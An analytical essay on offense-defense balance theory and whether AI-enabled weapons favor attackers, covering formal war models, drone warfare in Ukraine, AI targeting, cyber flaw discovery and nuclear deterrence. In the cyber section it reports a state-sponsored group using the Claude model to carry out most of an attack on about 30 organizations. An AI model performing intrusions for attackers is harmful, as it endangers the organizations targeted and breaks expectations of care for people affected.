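Suppose A, B and C each have resources of 1 per period and spend 0.4 on arms. To favor the U-shape argument, suppose also that a conquered country keeps its full value (μ = 1), that offense is so strong that states barely arm for war, and that each war costs 0.5 per period, as in the earlier example.

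| Outcome | Arms spending | Cost of war | Left for all three countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three keep an armed peace | 1.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| A conquers B, then A and C deter each other | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| A conquers B and then C | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

If A and C go on spending 40 percent of their resources on arms, conquering B saves nothing. The conquest would be worth its cost only if they could cut their combined arms spending from 1.2 to less than 0.7.

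Uniting n states by conquest takes n − 1 wars and ends n arms burdens. If every war costs the same and one follows quickly on another, conquest improves on peace only if

a > c·(n − 1)/n

If c is 0.5, the arms burden must exceed 0.25 when there are two states, 0.33 when there are three, and 0.43 when there are seven, as there were before Qin's conquests. Wars between larger states probably cost more, which would raise these figures.

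Balancing also lets states keep the peace with fewer arms. Suppose m is 0.5 and A puts everything it has into an attack on B, which has 0.4 in arms. A wins 56 percent of the time if B fights alone, 38 percent if C brings its own 0.4 to help B, and 64 percent if C joins A. If the three states could rely on one another to resist any attacker, each could cut its arms to 0.2 and an attacker would still win only 56 percent of the time. They would then have 2.4 left between them, more than if one state conquered the others. But under anarchy nobody can enforce a pledge to help, and each state would rather let another do the fighting.

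Governments can also misjudge which side other states will take. In *The Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) describes how German leaders before the First World War counted on bandwagoning. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg hoped that Germany's growing strength would persuade Britain to stop defending the balance of power. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff, thought Belgium might come to terms once it saw how serious its position was. Instead, Belgium fought, and Britain entered the war against Germany.

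Defenders of the U-shape thesis can reply that balancing takes time. If offense is strong enough, A can defeat B before C mobilizes and then attack C with twice C's resources. Conquest could continue this way until one state remained, as it did in China. Bandwagoning would make the process quicker and less bloody, as when Japanese warlords submitted to Hideyoshi. This is a good answer for a region where one state can reach and defeat all the others, but not for one where conquest stops halfway.

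Strong defense also looks less attractive once there are more than two states, because a state that is safe at home may do a great deal of harm elsewhere. Fearon notes that Britain fought 19 wars after 1815, the same number as Russia. Only France fought more, with 22. Britain could fight colonial wars with little risk at home because the English Channel protected it from invasion. Germany, whose borders were the most exposed of any European great power, fought fewer than half as many wars as any of these three. Britain's wealth and navy surely also contributed to its many wars.

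### Who loses when states are unequal

Two equal states that both attack have the same chance of winning, so both can expect to gain from a war that raises their total welfare. If the states are unequal, war may raise the total even though one of them expects to end up worse off.

States can be unequal because one learned to use a weapon before the other did. In 1940 Germany had nearly all its tanks in ten independent divisions, while France had spread more of its tanks among the infantry. Bressler and colleagues therefore suggest that a German attack on France had a greater advantage than a French attack on Germany would have had.

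Suppose two states have equal resources, but m is 5 when the better-prepared state attacks and only 0.5 when its rival does. If both attack and a coin flip decides which one gets the attacker's role, the better-prepared state wins 75 percent of the time. With μ at 1 and a war that costs 0.5 per period, the winner has 1.5 per period. If each state had 0.6 left under the old armed peace, their total rises from 1.2 to 1.5. But the better-prepared state can expect 1.13 and its rival only 0.38, over a third less than it had. The rival cannot avoid this loss by staying peaceful, because the better-prepared state will attack anyway.

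When states differ in size, strong offense can hurt the larger one. If one state has twice the other's resources and both mobilize fully and attack, the larger wins 67 percent of the time at m = 1 but only 53 percent at m = 25, because getting the attacker's role then matters far more than having the larger army. If both had been spending a quarter of their resources on arms, the larger state would get 1.5 per period from peace but could expect only 1.3 from war. The smaller state would get 0.75 from peace and could expect 1.2 from war.

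Bressler and colleagues say that giving each attacker its own offense-defense balance would complicate their analysis without changing its mechanisms. This reasonably defends their claim about total welfare, but it does not give the state that expects to lose any reason to welcome a stronger offense.

### Hidden strength and hidden intentions

A state that expects to lose a war could offer concessions to avoid it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such a deal. In his example, two states must divide $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

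Hidden information can prevent a deal. If both states are certain they will win, each values war at $80, so no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but a state has reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or to hide it if it plans a surprise.

Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. The Russians would not have believed mere assurances about this, and revealing the Japanese war plan would have made it less likely to work. Russia made no real concessions, and Japan attacked.

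Governments also hide how willing they are to fight. Suppose A can seize part of the $100, and B must then accept the loss or go to war. Each side is equally likely to win. War would cost A $20, but A does not know whether it would cost B $10 or $30. B will fight unless it keeps at least $40 if it is resolute (war costs it $10), or at least $20 if it is reluctant (war costs it $30). A can therefore take $60 without risking war. But if A thinks there is a three-in-four chance that B is reluctant, it does better to take $80, which is worth $67.50 on average but carries a one-in-four risk of war. B can announce that it is resolute, but the announcement gives A little reason to believe it, because a reluctant B would say the same.

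In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. Governments can make threats more believable by taking costly steps such as mobilizing troops, but these steps may make war more likely.

Offensive advantage creates a different problem because it can prevent states from keeping a deal even when they know everything about each other. A deal holds only if each state gets at least as much from peace as it could expect from a surprise attack. The model's formula gives the following results for Fearon's $100 example.

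| Offensive advantage (m) | Chance that a surprise attack wins | Least that each state will accept | Splits that both will keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | $13 | From $13 to $87 |
| 1 | 50% | $30 | From $30 to $70 |
| 1.5 | 60% | $40 | From $40 to $60 |
| 2 | 67% | $47 | From $47 to $53 |
| 3 | 75% | $55 | None |

Once m exceeds about 2.3, no split will last. Both states would still prefer $50 each to a war in which neither knows who will strike first, but neither can trust the other to settle for $50.

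Fearon doubts that this problem often causes war by itself. In July 1914 European governments thought striking first was a great advantage, yet they had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more likely that offensive advantage makes hidden information more dangerous by leaving less room for error, although elsewhere he calls this "something of a conjecture".

The $100 example supports him only in part. At m = 1.5, B's stronger threat costs A $10 whether A plays safe or gambles, so A has no more reason to gamble than before. At m = 2, a resolute B would demand $57 to keep the peace, while A could expect $47 from attacking. Those amounts add up to more than $100, so the two cannot reach a deal even if A knows exactly what B wants.

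Strong offense may also make governments more secretive. Van Evera argues that they conceal their plans, demands and even grievances for fear of provoking an enemy to strike first.

Hidden information may deepen the U-shape, provided that governments know what m is. Under strong defense, the range of acceptable deals is so wide that governments can misjudge each other and still settle. Under very strong offense, they will fight whatever they know, and mistakes about the enemy's strength matter less. At m = 25, a state that strikes first wins 96 percent of the time against an equal army and 93 percent against one twice as large. At m = 1, doubling the enemy's army lowers the attacker's chances from 50 to 33 percent. Ignorance therefore probably does the most harm near the middle, where states could keep the peace but have little room for error.

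### The cult of the offensive

Van Evera, like Jervis, argues that European governments badly misjudged m before 1914. The American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had all shown the defender's advantage, yet every European power adopted an offensive military doctrine between 1892 and 1913. General Joffre declared that the French army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive". Bethmann Hollweg expected war to be a "brief storm".

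Some of the reasoning was poor. Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, claimed to prove mathematically that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attacked 1,000 and everyone fired once a minute, the attackers would fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. With guns that fired ten times a minute, the difference would grow to 10,000. But the ratio is two to one in both cases, and Foch ignored the fact that trenches protect defenders while attackers cross open ground. British and French officers also argued that attacking raised morale, and that high morale could overcome firepower.

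Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, disputes this account for Germany, the most important case. He argues from newly available evidence that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, knowing it would almost certainly be long and bloody. If so, a mistaken belief in easy conquest did not cause their decision. Lieber's evidence concerns what a few leaders privately expected, while much of Van Evera's comes from public statements and military writing, so leaders may have been less deluded than their generals' speeches suggest. Lieber's account is no better for the U-shape thesis, since it means that a government chose war without expecting a quick victory with small losses.

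In the model, a false belief in offense can do serious harm. In the version where a stronger offense shortens wars, suppose μ is 0.5, each operation costs 0.25, and both governments believe m is 5 when it is really 0.5.

| | What they expect | What they get | What they could have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A quick war | A long war | Peace without arms |
| Average number of operations | 1.2 | 3 | 0 |
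| Total welfare | 15.5 | 11.0 | 25 |

The two governments fight because they think offense is strong, but the length of the war depends on the actual offense-defense balance. The opposite mistake can be harmless. If m were really 5 but both believed it was 0.5, they would disarm and enjoy the full 25 as long as neither discovered the truth.

Bressler and colleagues urge caution for this reason, and list six invasions that people expected to be swift and decisive.

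| Invasion | Length of the war | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Japan into Korea, 1592 | Over six years, with a long truce | Japan withdrew |
| Austria-Hungary into Serbia, 1914 | Over four years | Austria-Hungary collapsed |
| Japan into China, 1937 | Eight years | Japan surrendered |
| Germany into the Soviet Union, 1941 | Nearly four years | Germany surrendered |
| North Korea into South Korea, 1950 | Three years | An armistice near the original border |
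| Iraq into Iran, 1980 | Nearly eight years | A ceasefire near the original border |

None of these attackers made lasting gains of any size. But the list includes only failures, so it does not show how often governments misjudge their chances. Fearon's 1997 paper cites figures from Kevin Wang and James Lee Ray, who found that great powers won 74 percent of the wars they started in the nineteenth century and 67 percent of those between 1900 and 1991. Leaders also have strong reasons to judge carefully. Another study Fearon cites found that 44 percent of regimes that started and lost a war fell violently during the war or within three years of its end. Governments thus seem better at predicting who will win than the list suggests, but they can still badly underestimate how much they will lose in the war even when they are right about the winner.

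A supporter of the U-shape thesis can answer that these cases are evidence against mistaken belief in offensive advantage, not against offensive advantage itself. If governments attack because they believe offense is strong, they are better off being right, since total welfare in the example is then 15.5 instead of 11. But total welfare would be 25 if they were convinced that defense is strong.

### How attackers and defenders adapt

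The balance may change even after a government has judged it correctly. Europe's bastioned fortresses undid much of the advantage that siege cannon had given attackers. In the eighteenth century Frederick the Great, who had won many battles, wrote that the most a prince could hope to gain was "some small city on the frontier" or land that would not repay the interest on the cost of the campaign.

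On the Western Front, it was the attackers who adapted. In the Second Battle of Champagne in 1915, French forces had three times as many men and guns as the Germans facing them but failed to break through. Long bombardments before the big offensives of 1916 and 1917 also showed the defenders where to expect the attack.

By the spring of 1918, the Germans had trained special assault troops and learned to move their artillery fire forward just ahead of the infantry. They gained more ground than any attacker in the west since the first month of the war, but fell short of Paris and the vital railway at Amiens. The Allies then used tanks to cross open ground under fire, and made many smaller, less predictable attacks along the front. Offense had become much more effective, but only after more than three years of fighting had killed millions of people.

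The Soviet Union adapted in the other direction. In the second half of 1941 it suffered about four million casualties, including three million prisoners, many of whom the Germans had surrounded near the front. By November Soviet forces were building layered defenses around Moscow. In 1942 they retreated more readily to avoid encirclement, and by 1943 they could stop a major German offensive at Kursk.

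In each case, the side at a disadvantage worked to reduce it. Such efforts tend to push an extreme balance back toward the middle, where Bressler and colleagues think states are worst off. This is a problem for both strong defense and strong offense, though strong defense at least gives states peace with little military spending while it lasts.

A temporary advantage can also cause war. Fearon's 1995 article explains why with a model of a state whose power is about to decline. Suppose the state has an even chance of winning a war this year but only a 30 percent chance from next year on, because its rival is adapting. It values each year's gains at 90 percent of the previous year's, and its losses from a war would equal what the disputed issues are worth in one year. Fighting now is then worth four times the issues' value this year. Peace would be worth only 2.8 times that value, even if the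 rival gave up everything this year, because the rival would use its new strength to demand more from next year on. The rival would be willing to promise not to, but nobody could enforce the promise.

The best reply in support of the U-shape thesis is that offense needs to stay strong only until one side wins. Victory is permanent in the model, so it doesn't matter whether the defender would have learned to stop the attack a year later. France fell in six weeks in 1940, before it could adapt. Bressler and colleagues point out that Paris was close to the German border, while the Soviet Union had enough territory to survive repeated defeats and learn from them. But defeating France did not end the war for Germany, which still had to fight Britain, and later the Soviet Union and the United States. An attacker with several rivals must conquer them all before any of those remaining learns how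 to stop it.

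## Whether AI favors attackers

AI is changing several kinds of fighting, and both attackers and defenders can use it. Software that spots tanks in drone video can help protect a border or prepare an invasion. AI's effect on offensive advantage, m, therefore depends on whether states are fighting over land, striking from the air or attacking computer networks.

Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that a technology can create a new form of conflict, as computer networks did, or change an existing one, as machine guns did. It can also give both sides much more of what they already use. They expect this last effect to be large for AI, because copying software costs almost nothing and some robots may become very cheap to build.

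### Why equal growth can change the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion shows how the balance can shift even if both armies grow at the same rate. An attacker can strike at any of ten sectors along a border. The defender doesn't know which, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own in as few sectors as it can. Each sector has room for a limited number of troops before they get in one another's way. In each local battle, the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes.

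Suppose a sector has room for 10,000 attackers. If each army has 10,000 soldiers, only 1,000 defenders hold each sector. The attacker sends all 10,000 soldiers to one sector, loses 2,000 and gets 8,000 through.

| Size of each army | Defenders per sector | Sectors attacked | Attackers who break through | Share of the attacking army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 | 80% |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 12,000 | 60% |
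| 30,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 12,000 | 40% |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 20% |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

When both armies grow, the attacker benefits at first, because the defender's line is still thin and a larger army can break it in more places. Further growth helps the defender, who can then hold every sector strongly. This pattern depends on how one measures success. Garfinkel and Dafoe count the soldiers who break through, and that number rises before it falls. The share of the attacking army that breaks through falls from the start.

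New technology can also make it harder for an attacker to hide where it will strike. The attacker in this model relies on that secrecy, as the Allies did before landing in Normandy in 1944. If AI can pick out a gathering army in drone and satellite images, the defender can move its troops to the right place in time.

Weapons that make crowding deadly also help the defender. With 20,000 soldiers on each side, a total of 12,000 attackers break through if 10,000 can gather in a sector. That total falls to 6,000 if only 6,000 can gather there, and to zero if only 4,000 can.

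### Drones and the front in Ukraine

The ground war in Ukraine has come close to that last case. Drones watch the front and attack whatever moves within what soldiers call the kill zone. Open Forum's *Ukraine’s drones take the fight to Russia* puts the zone's initial depth at about 5 to 10 kilometers. By May 2026 it reached 15 to 25 kilometers from the front line, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026). A Ukrainian corps commander quoted in Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine’s eastern kill zone is 25 km deep* expects it to reach 30 kilometers by the end of the year.

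The Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, finds that neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army has been able to gather enough troops or heavy equipment within 30 kilometers of the front for a major breakthrough. Since 2025 Russia has mostly attacked with groups of one to three soldiers on foot. These groups try to slip between Ukrainian positions, meet behind them and attack a strongpoint with about a squad.

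This method has become slower and more expensive. The table uses the institute's estimates, including the November figure reported in *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026).

| Period | Russian advance |
|---|---|
| January to April 2025 | 9.8 square kilometers a day |
| All of 2025 | 13.2 square kilometers a day |
| January to April 2026 | 2.9 square kilometers a day |
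| October 2026 | Net loss of territory |
| November 2026 | Net gain of less than 0.7 square kilometers a day |

The figure for early 2026 leaves out areas that Russian soldiers had infiltrated but did not control. Including them raises the average to about 4.6 square kilometers a day through late May, still less than half the rate of a year earlier.

Even at its 2025 pace of 13.2 square kilometers a day, Russia would need about a hundred years to take the rest of Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* reports that in the main Russian effort of that period, at least 170,000 soldiers took 21 months to advance 39 kilometers, or about 60 meters a day.

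Drones now cause most of the casualties in the war in Ukraine. Euromaidan Press attributes up to 90 percent of Russian casualties to first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. It reports that Russia launched 301,000 of them in a single month and that Ukraine launched about 50 percent more. In United24 Media's *Ukraine’s Combat Drone Effectiveness Jumps From 4% to 33%*, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, estimates that drones supply about 60 percent of the firepower along the front and artillery about 40 percent.

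Ukraine's General Staff estimated that 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in November 2026. That is about 350 for every square kilometer that Russian forces captured or secured that month. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold* relies on territorial data from DeepState, a Ukrainian project that maps the front. Ukraine has reason to exaggerate Russian losses, so the trend in its estimates is more reliable than their level.

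Wounded soldiers are also more likely to die. Early in the war, about three Russians were wounded for each one killed, but Euromaidan Press cites an estimate of 1.3 for 2025. Drones make it hard to evacuate anyone from the kill zone. Ukraine increasingly sends robots instead of people. According to The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), its ground robots carried out more than 7,000 supply, evacuation and other missions in January.

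This is good evidence that large numbers of cheap drones lower m when two prepared armies both have them, but we can infer little from it about a surprise attack on a country with few drones and no defense in depth.

AI's contribution to the result is harder to judge. Human pilots still steer most small attack drones, although some can guide themselves over the last stretch to the target if jamming cuts the connection. Ukraine's Delta software combines drone video, sensor data and weapons information into one live map, and the defense ministry made it mandatory for all units in August 2025.

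More capable AI might matter most by replacing skilled pilots. Russia's elite drone unit, Rubikon, became much less effective after Ukraine started hunting its operators in 2025, and it has struggled to maintain quality as it expands. An army could copy good piloting software onto every drone it built, so killing an operator would no longer destroy years of experience.

### Drones that help an attack

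The same drones can support an offensive. In 2025 Rubikon's attacks on Ukrainian supply roads weakened the defenders of Pokrovsk until Russian infantry could take the city. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia captured 31 to 34 percent more territory in 2025 than in 2024, after it switched from massed assaults to small groups. If drones simply favored defenders, Russia should have gained less territory as drones multiplied.

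Ukraine then used a similar method more successfully. It destroyed Russian radars and air defenses, and in the spring of 2026 its drones began hitting trucks more than 100 kilometers behind the front. In March its armored vehicles got 19 kilometers behind previously observed Russian positions in one southern sector. The Institute for the Study of War said Ukraine could not have brought such vehicles so close to Russian drones in 2025. It forecast more movement on the battlefield until Russia found a countermeasure.

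In June, the analysis site Re: Russia went further, describing a real risk that parts of the Russian front would collapse within three to six months if Russia failed to adapt and could not replace its losses. No such collapse had happened by early December.

Analysts disagree about who gained ground in the autumn. The Institute for the Study of War recorded a small Russian gain for November, whereas Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, found that Russia lost ground six weeks in a row. The same article also found that Ukraine captured nothing in the last week of the month. On either count, the changes were tiny for a front more than 700 miles long. Myre (2026), in *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone*, reports that the front has barely moved in four years.

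So far, drones have stopped offensives more reliably than they have enabled them. Attackers can weaken a sector by cutting its supplies, but their troops must eventually leave cover and cross ground that the defender's remaining drones can reach. The defender's advantage could disappear if one side learned to clear the sky of enemy drones for a few days at a time.

### Fast destruction from the air

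On land, better surveillance tends to help the defender, because an invading army has to gather and move. In an air campaign, it more often helps the attacker, who needs to find targets.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 showed how fast this process has become. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

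The rapid targeting was not always accurate. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. A count of targets struck can overstate the military effect if planners chose some of the targets by mistake.

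The campaign is also weak evidence about how easy conquest is, because bombing alone cannot hold territory. The United States was also much stronger than Iran and could have hit many Iranian targets without AI, so much of the result reflects the balance of power rather than m.

Fast targeting could still make conquest easier if an army were ready to follow the strikes. In the U-shape model's formula, destroying a share d of the defender's arms before the battle has the same effect as dividing m by 1 − d. The table starts from m = 0.5 and equal arms on both sides before the strikes.

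| Share of the defender's arms destroyed first | Effective m | Attacker's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 33% |
| 20% | 0.63 | 38% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 80% | 2.5 | 71% |

Whether AI raises that share depends on what limits the attack. Suppose planners can identify only 200 targets before the enemy scatters its forces. Software that identifies 1,000 in the same time could raise the share a lot, but it would help much less if the attacker had only 200 missiles ready. Defenders can also respond with decoys, shelters and launchers that keep moving.

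Shooting down the missiles may not solve the problem. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard model in which a defender divides its interceptors evenly among incoming missiles. If A is the number of missiles and D the number of interceptors, the expected number of hits is

Q·A·(1 − P)^(D/A)

Here P is the chance that one interceptor destroys its missile, and Q is the chance that a surviving missile hits its target. If P is 0.7, Q is 1 and the defender launches one interceptor per missile, ten missiles produce three hits on average, and 100 produce 30. Unlike in the ground model, growth on both sides always helps the attacker. A defender could reverse this only by filling the air around the target with interceptors, which would get in one another's way.

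AI could help the defender by making interceptors more accurate. If P, the chance of intercepting each missile, rose to 0.9, only ten of 100 missiles would hit. But if the attacker then built three times as many missiles and the defender three times as many interceptors, 30 would hit, as many as before the improvement.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones might behave differently from missiles because defending drones could hover around a target, coordinate their movements and attack several intruders in turn. A large enough swarm might therefore leave no gap in the defense. They consider this plausible but far from certain.

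Russia's long-range campaign in Ukraine shows that destruction can be easy even when short-range drones make territory hard to take. *The Geography of Coercion*, from the Washington research center CSIS, analyzes damage reports from 2023 to early 2026. It finds that reported damage rose sharply and became concentrated in frontline and southern regions, large cities and areas with industry, energy facilities or ports. CSIS interprets the strikes as coercion, meant to wear down Ukraine's ability to fight, govern and negotiate. AI therefore probably favors whoever strikes first from the air at fixed or slow-moving targets, but this raises m only if ground forces can exploit the damage.

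### Finding and repairing flaws in software

In cyber operations, attackers and defenders often look for the same software flaws. An attacker can use a flaw to break in, but a defender who finds it first can repair it. Specialists call a flaw unknown to the defender a zero day.

Garfinkel and Dafoe model this search too. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender independently finds D. On average, the attacker then has this many zero days:

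A·(N − D)/N

If there are ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find two, the attacker has 1.6 zero days on average. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. If each finds eight, the average falls back to 1.6, and if both find all ten, the attacker has none. Improving both sides' search tools therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

But the model assumes that a flaw is repaired as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a repair, test it and install it on every affected machine, and a hospital or power plant may be unable to shut down its equipment for the installation. The next table accounts for this delay by assuming that, before an attack, defenders repair only some of the flaws they have found.

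| Flaws each side finds, out of ten | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | If they repair 80% in time | If they repair half in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

If defenders repair half or less of what they find, better search tools never start to favor them. How quickly defenders make repairs can matter more than how well they search.

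Shared tools would help defenders, because if both sides' software found the same five flaws, the attacker would have no zero days instead of 2.5. New code would help attackers. If AI doubled the number of flaws to 20 and each side found ten instead of five, the attacker's zero days would double to five.

In August 2025 the US military research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched widely used software for flaws that the organizers had planted. The systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43. They also discovered 18 real flaws. But a repair protects users only after they install it, and the contest did not test how quickly they would do so.

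In November of that year, the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations. The model carried out most of the operation itself, and the group broke into a few of the organizations. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also describes growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real attacks. Models have improved a great deal since these cases, which makes slow repair more dangerous.

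### Who gains from AI in cyber operations

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that cyber operations favor attackers and nine that they favor defenders, then asked how AI would change each one. Lohn concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer.

The number of targets matters most to attackers who don't care which victim they hit. Suppose each attack on a hospital has a 5 percent chance of success. A criminal who uses AI to attack ten hospitals instead of one raises the chance of at least one success from 5 to 40 percent. To bring that chance back to 5 percent, the hospitals would have to cut each attack's chance of success to about 0.5 percent. A government that needs to disable one particular air-defense network gains much less from being able to attack many others. Lohn adds that frequent attacks give defenders more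 chances to discover a method and warn one another.

Defenders have an advantage because they work on their own machines, where they can run large AI models and scan a gigabyte of software for flaws. An intruder must either use a small program or send data out of the network, which risks discovery. Good AI would also help small organizations most, since large banks and technology firms already employ experts around the clock.

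AI can weaken the systems it is supposed to protect. Attackers may be able to deceive a defensive AI system, and organizations that share the same system may share its weaknesses. Companies may also remove the manual controls that let people keep working during an attack, as in Lohn's example of a self-driving car with no steering wheel.

Preparation time may be especially important for m. Breaking into a well-defended network can take months, and some analysts believe Russia's cyber forces had too little warning to prepare for the 2022 invasion. If AI cut preparation to days, a government could disable communications or air defenses at the start of a sudden attack. Lohn cautions that the whole operation stays slow if any one step is slow.

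Access to the best models will also affect who gains. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that new abilities first appear in the models of the biggest spenders and then become cheap enough for others. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The leading developers could use their head start to find and repair flaws before weaker attackers discover them. This is a good defense against criminals and poorer states, but a weaker one against another leading power, which could use its own best model to attack before the repairs were finished.

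AI is likely to help defenders of well-run networks that can patch flaws within hours. It is likely to help attackers against old equipment, small organizations without expert support, and any large group of targets where attackers need to breach only one.

### Do skill and adaptation matter more?

Some scholars doubt that new technology makes much difference in any of these areas. Stephen Biddle argued in a 2023 essay, *Back in the Trenches*, that the war in Ukraine looked much like earlier wars despite its drones. Tank losses in Ukraine were heavy, but Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had owned at the start of that year. Biddle argued that how armies use their forces still matters more than their technology.

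The early part of the war supports this view. In September 2022 Ukraine broke through a thinly held Russian line near Kharkiv and retook thousands of square kilometers within weeks. Its southern offensive the next summer failed against deep, prepared defenses, although the weapons on both sides had changed little.

Biddle wrote before drones supplied most of the firepower at the front, and the kill zone is now several times deeper than when it first appeared. Skill alone can't easily explain why massed armored attacks have nearly disappeared, since both armies have stopped making them regularly.

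Skill may still explain why one side does better than the other under these conditions. The Institute for the Study of War attributes Ukraine's gains in early 2026 to a combination of better planning, a new corps structure, the campaign against Russian air defenses and new drones. SpaceX also played a part. The institute's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes how Russia extended the reach of its drones by fitting them with terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. SpaceX later blocked Russian users.

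AI makes technology harder to separate from skill, because software can now do some of the work of planners, pilots and security experts. As Fearon argued about Germany's tanks in 1940, an advantage that only one state has changes the balance of power rather than m. The effect on m appears only when both states have the software, and by then both may have changed how they fight. Early successes with military AI are therefore unreliable evidence about the lasting offense-defense balance.

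### Why the effects do not add up to one balance

*An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?* (Burdette et al., RAND, 2025) divides the effects of AI on war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. Only the cyber contest directly sets attack against defense. Better detection, for instance, exposes both an army gathering to invade and the missile launchers that might deter the invasion.

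Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, likewise note that one AI system can favor offense in one use and defense in another. They suspect that harmful uses often have an initial advantage, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. That seems right for fraud and many cyberattacks, but it fits the ground war in Ukraine poorly, because there the attacker must coordinate more than the defender.

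The two states in a conflict can also face different balances, as Germany and France did in 1940. The Course Correct, a newsletter on catastrophic risks, combines the two balances into one figure, using two invented countries as an example. Countryland must spend three times as much to attack Nationplace as Nationplace spends on defense, but Nationplace can attack for only a sixth of what Countryland must spend on defense. Multiplying the two ratios of attack cost to defense cost gives 3 × 1/6, or one half. The newsletter interprets a result below one as an overall advantage for offense, even though Nationplace is easy to defend in this example. AI could create different balances like these if one state had open plains and the other had mountains where it could hide its drones.

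A stronger defense in one area can even encourage attacks in another. In the same example, Countryland builds walls against its neighbors. One neighbor, Stateground, secretly has a contagious biological weapon, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear. Drones used for defense could likewise free a state to bomb its neighbor's power stations, much as the English Channel freed Britain to fight abroad.

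## How far the argument carries over to AI-enabled weapons

Even if AI gave attackers a large advantage in most kinds of fighting, whether this left states better off would still depend on how much they lose in war, what they gain from conquest, what they give up to keep the peace and what a victory settles. AI could change all of these too.

Bressler and colleagues briefly note that nine countries have nuclear weapons and many others rely on a nuclear-armed ally. The Pyrrhic victory condition, under which even certain victory is worse than peace, may therefore already hold for much of the world. If so, these states have no reason to attack one another even if AI-enabled weapons favor offense. Bressler and colleagues add in a footnote that effective missile defense would weaken this protection.

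### How certain an attacker must be

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. The United States spreads its weapons among submarines, bombers and missiles in hardened silos. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also put missiles on trucks that move between hiding places.

In the worked example, certain victory over an unarmed neighbor is worth 14.5 to a state, compared with 12.5 for peace. Suppose instead that the neighbor has nuclear weapons, and that if any survive the attack, they ruin the attacker as completely as a defeat would. Attacking is then worse than peace on average once the chance of retaliation exceeds 15 percent. Real leaders would probably demand much better odds, because the model compares only average payoffs.

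Even 85 percent confidence is hard to reach when the attacker must destroy many targets at once. The table shows the chance that no target survives, assuming the outcome against each one is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each target | 5 targets | 10 targets | 50 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |

In practice, successes and failures would be correlated, because a breakthrough in detection could expose a whole fleet and a good countermeasure could hide it again.

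### Could AI find submarines and missile trucks?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) argues that a country with a large lead in AI might manage such an attack by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and some lasers can detect a submerged one down to 200 meters in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine. The radar satellites could also look for missile trucks. Pimpale thinks cost has been the main obstacle, and that AI could remove it by automating engineering work.

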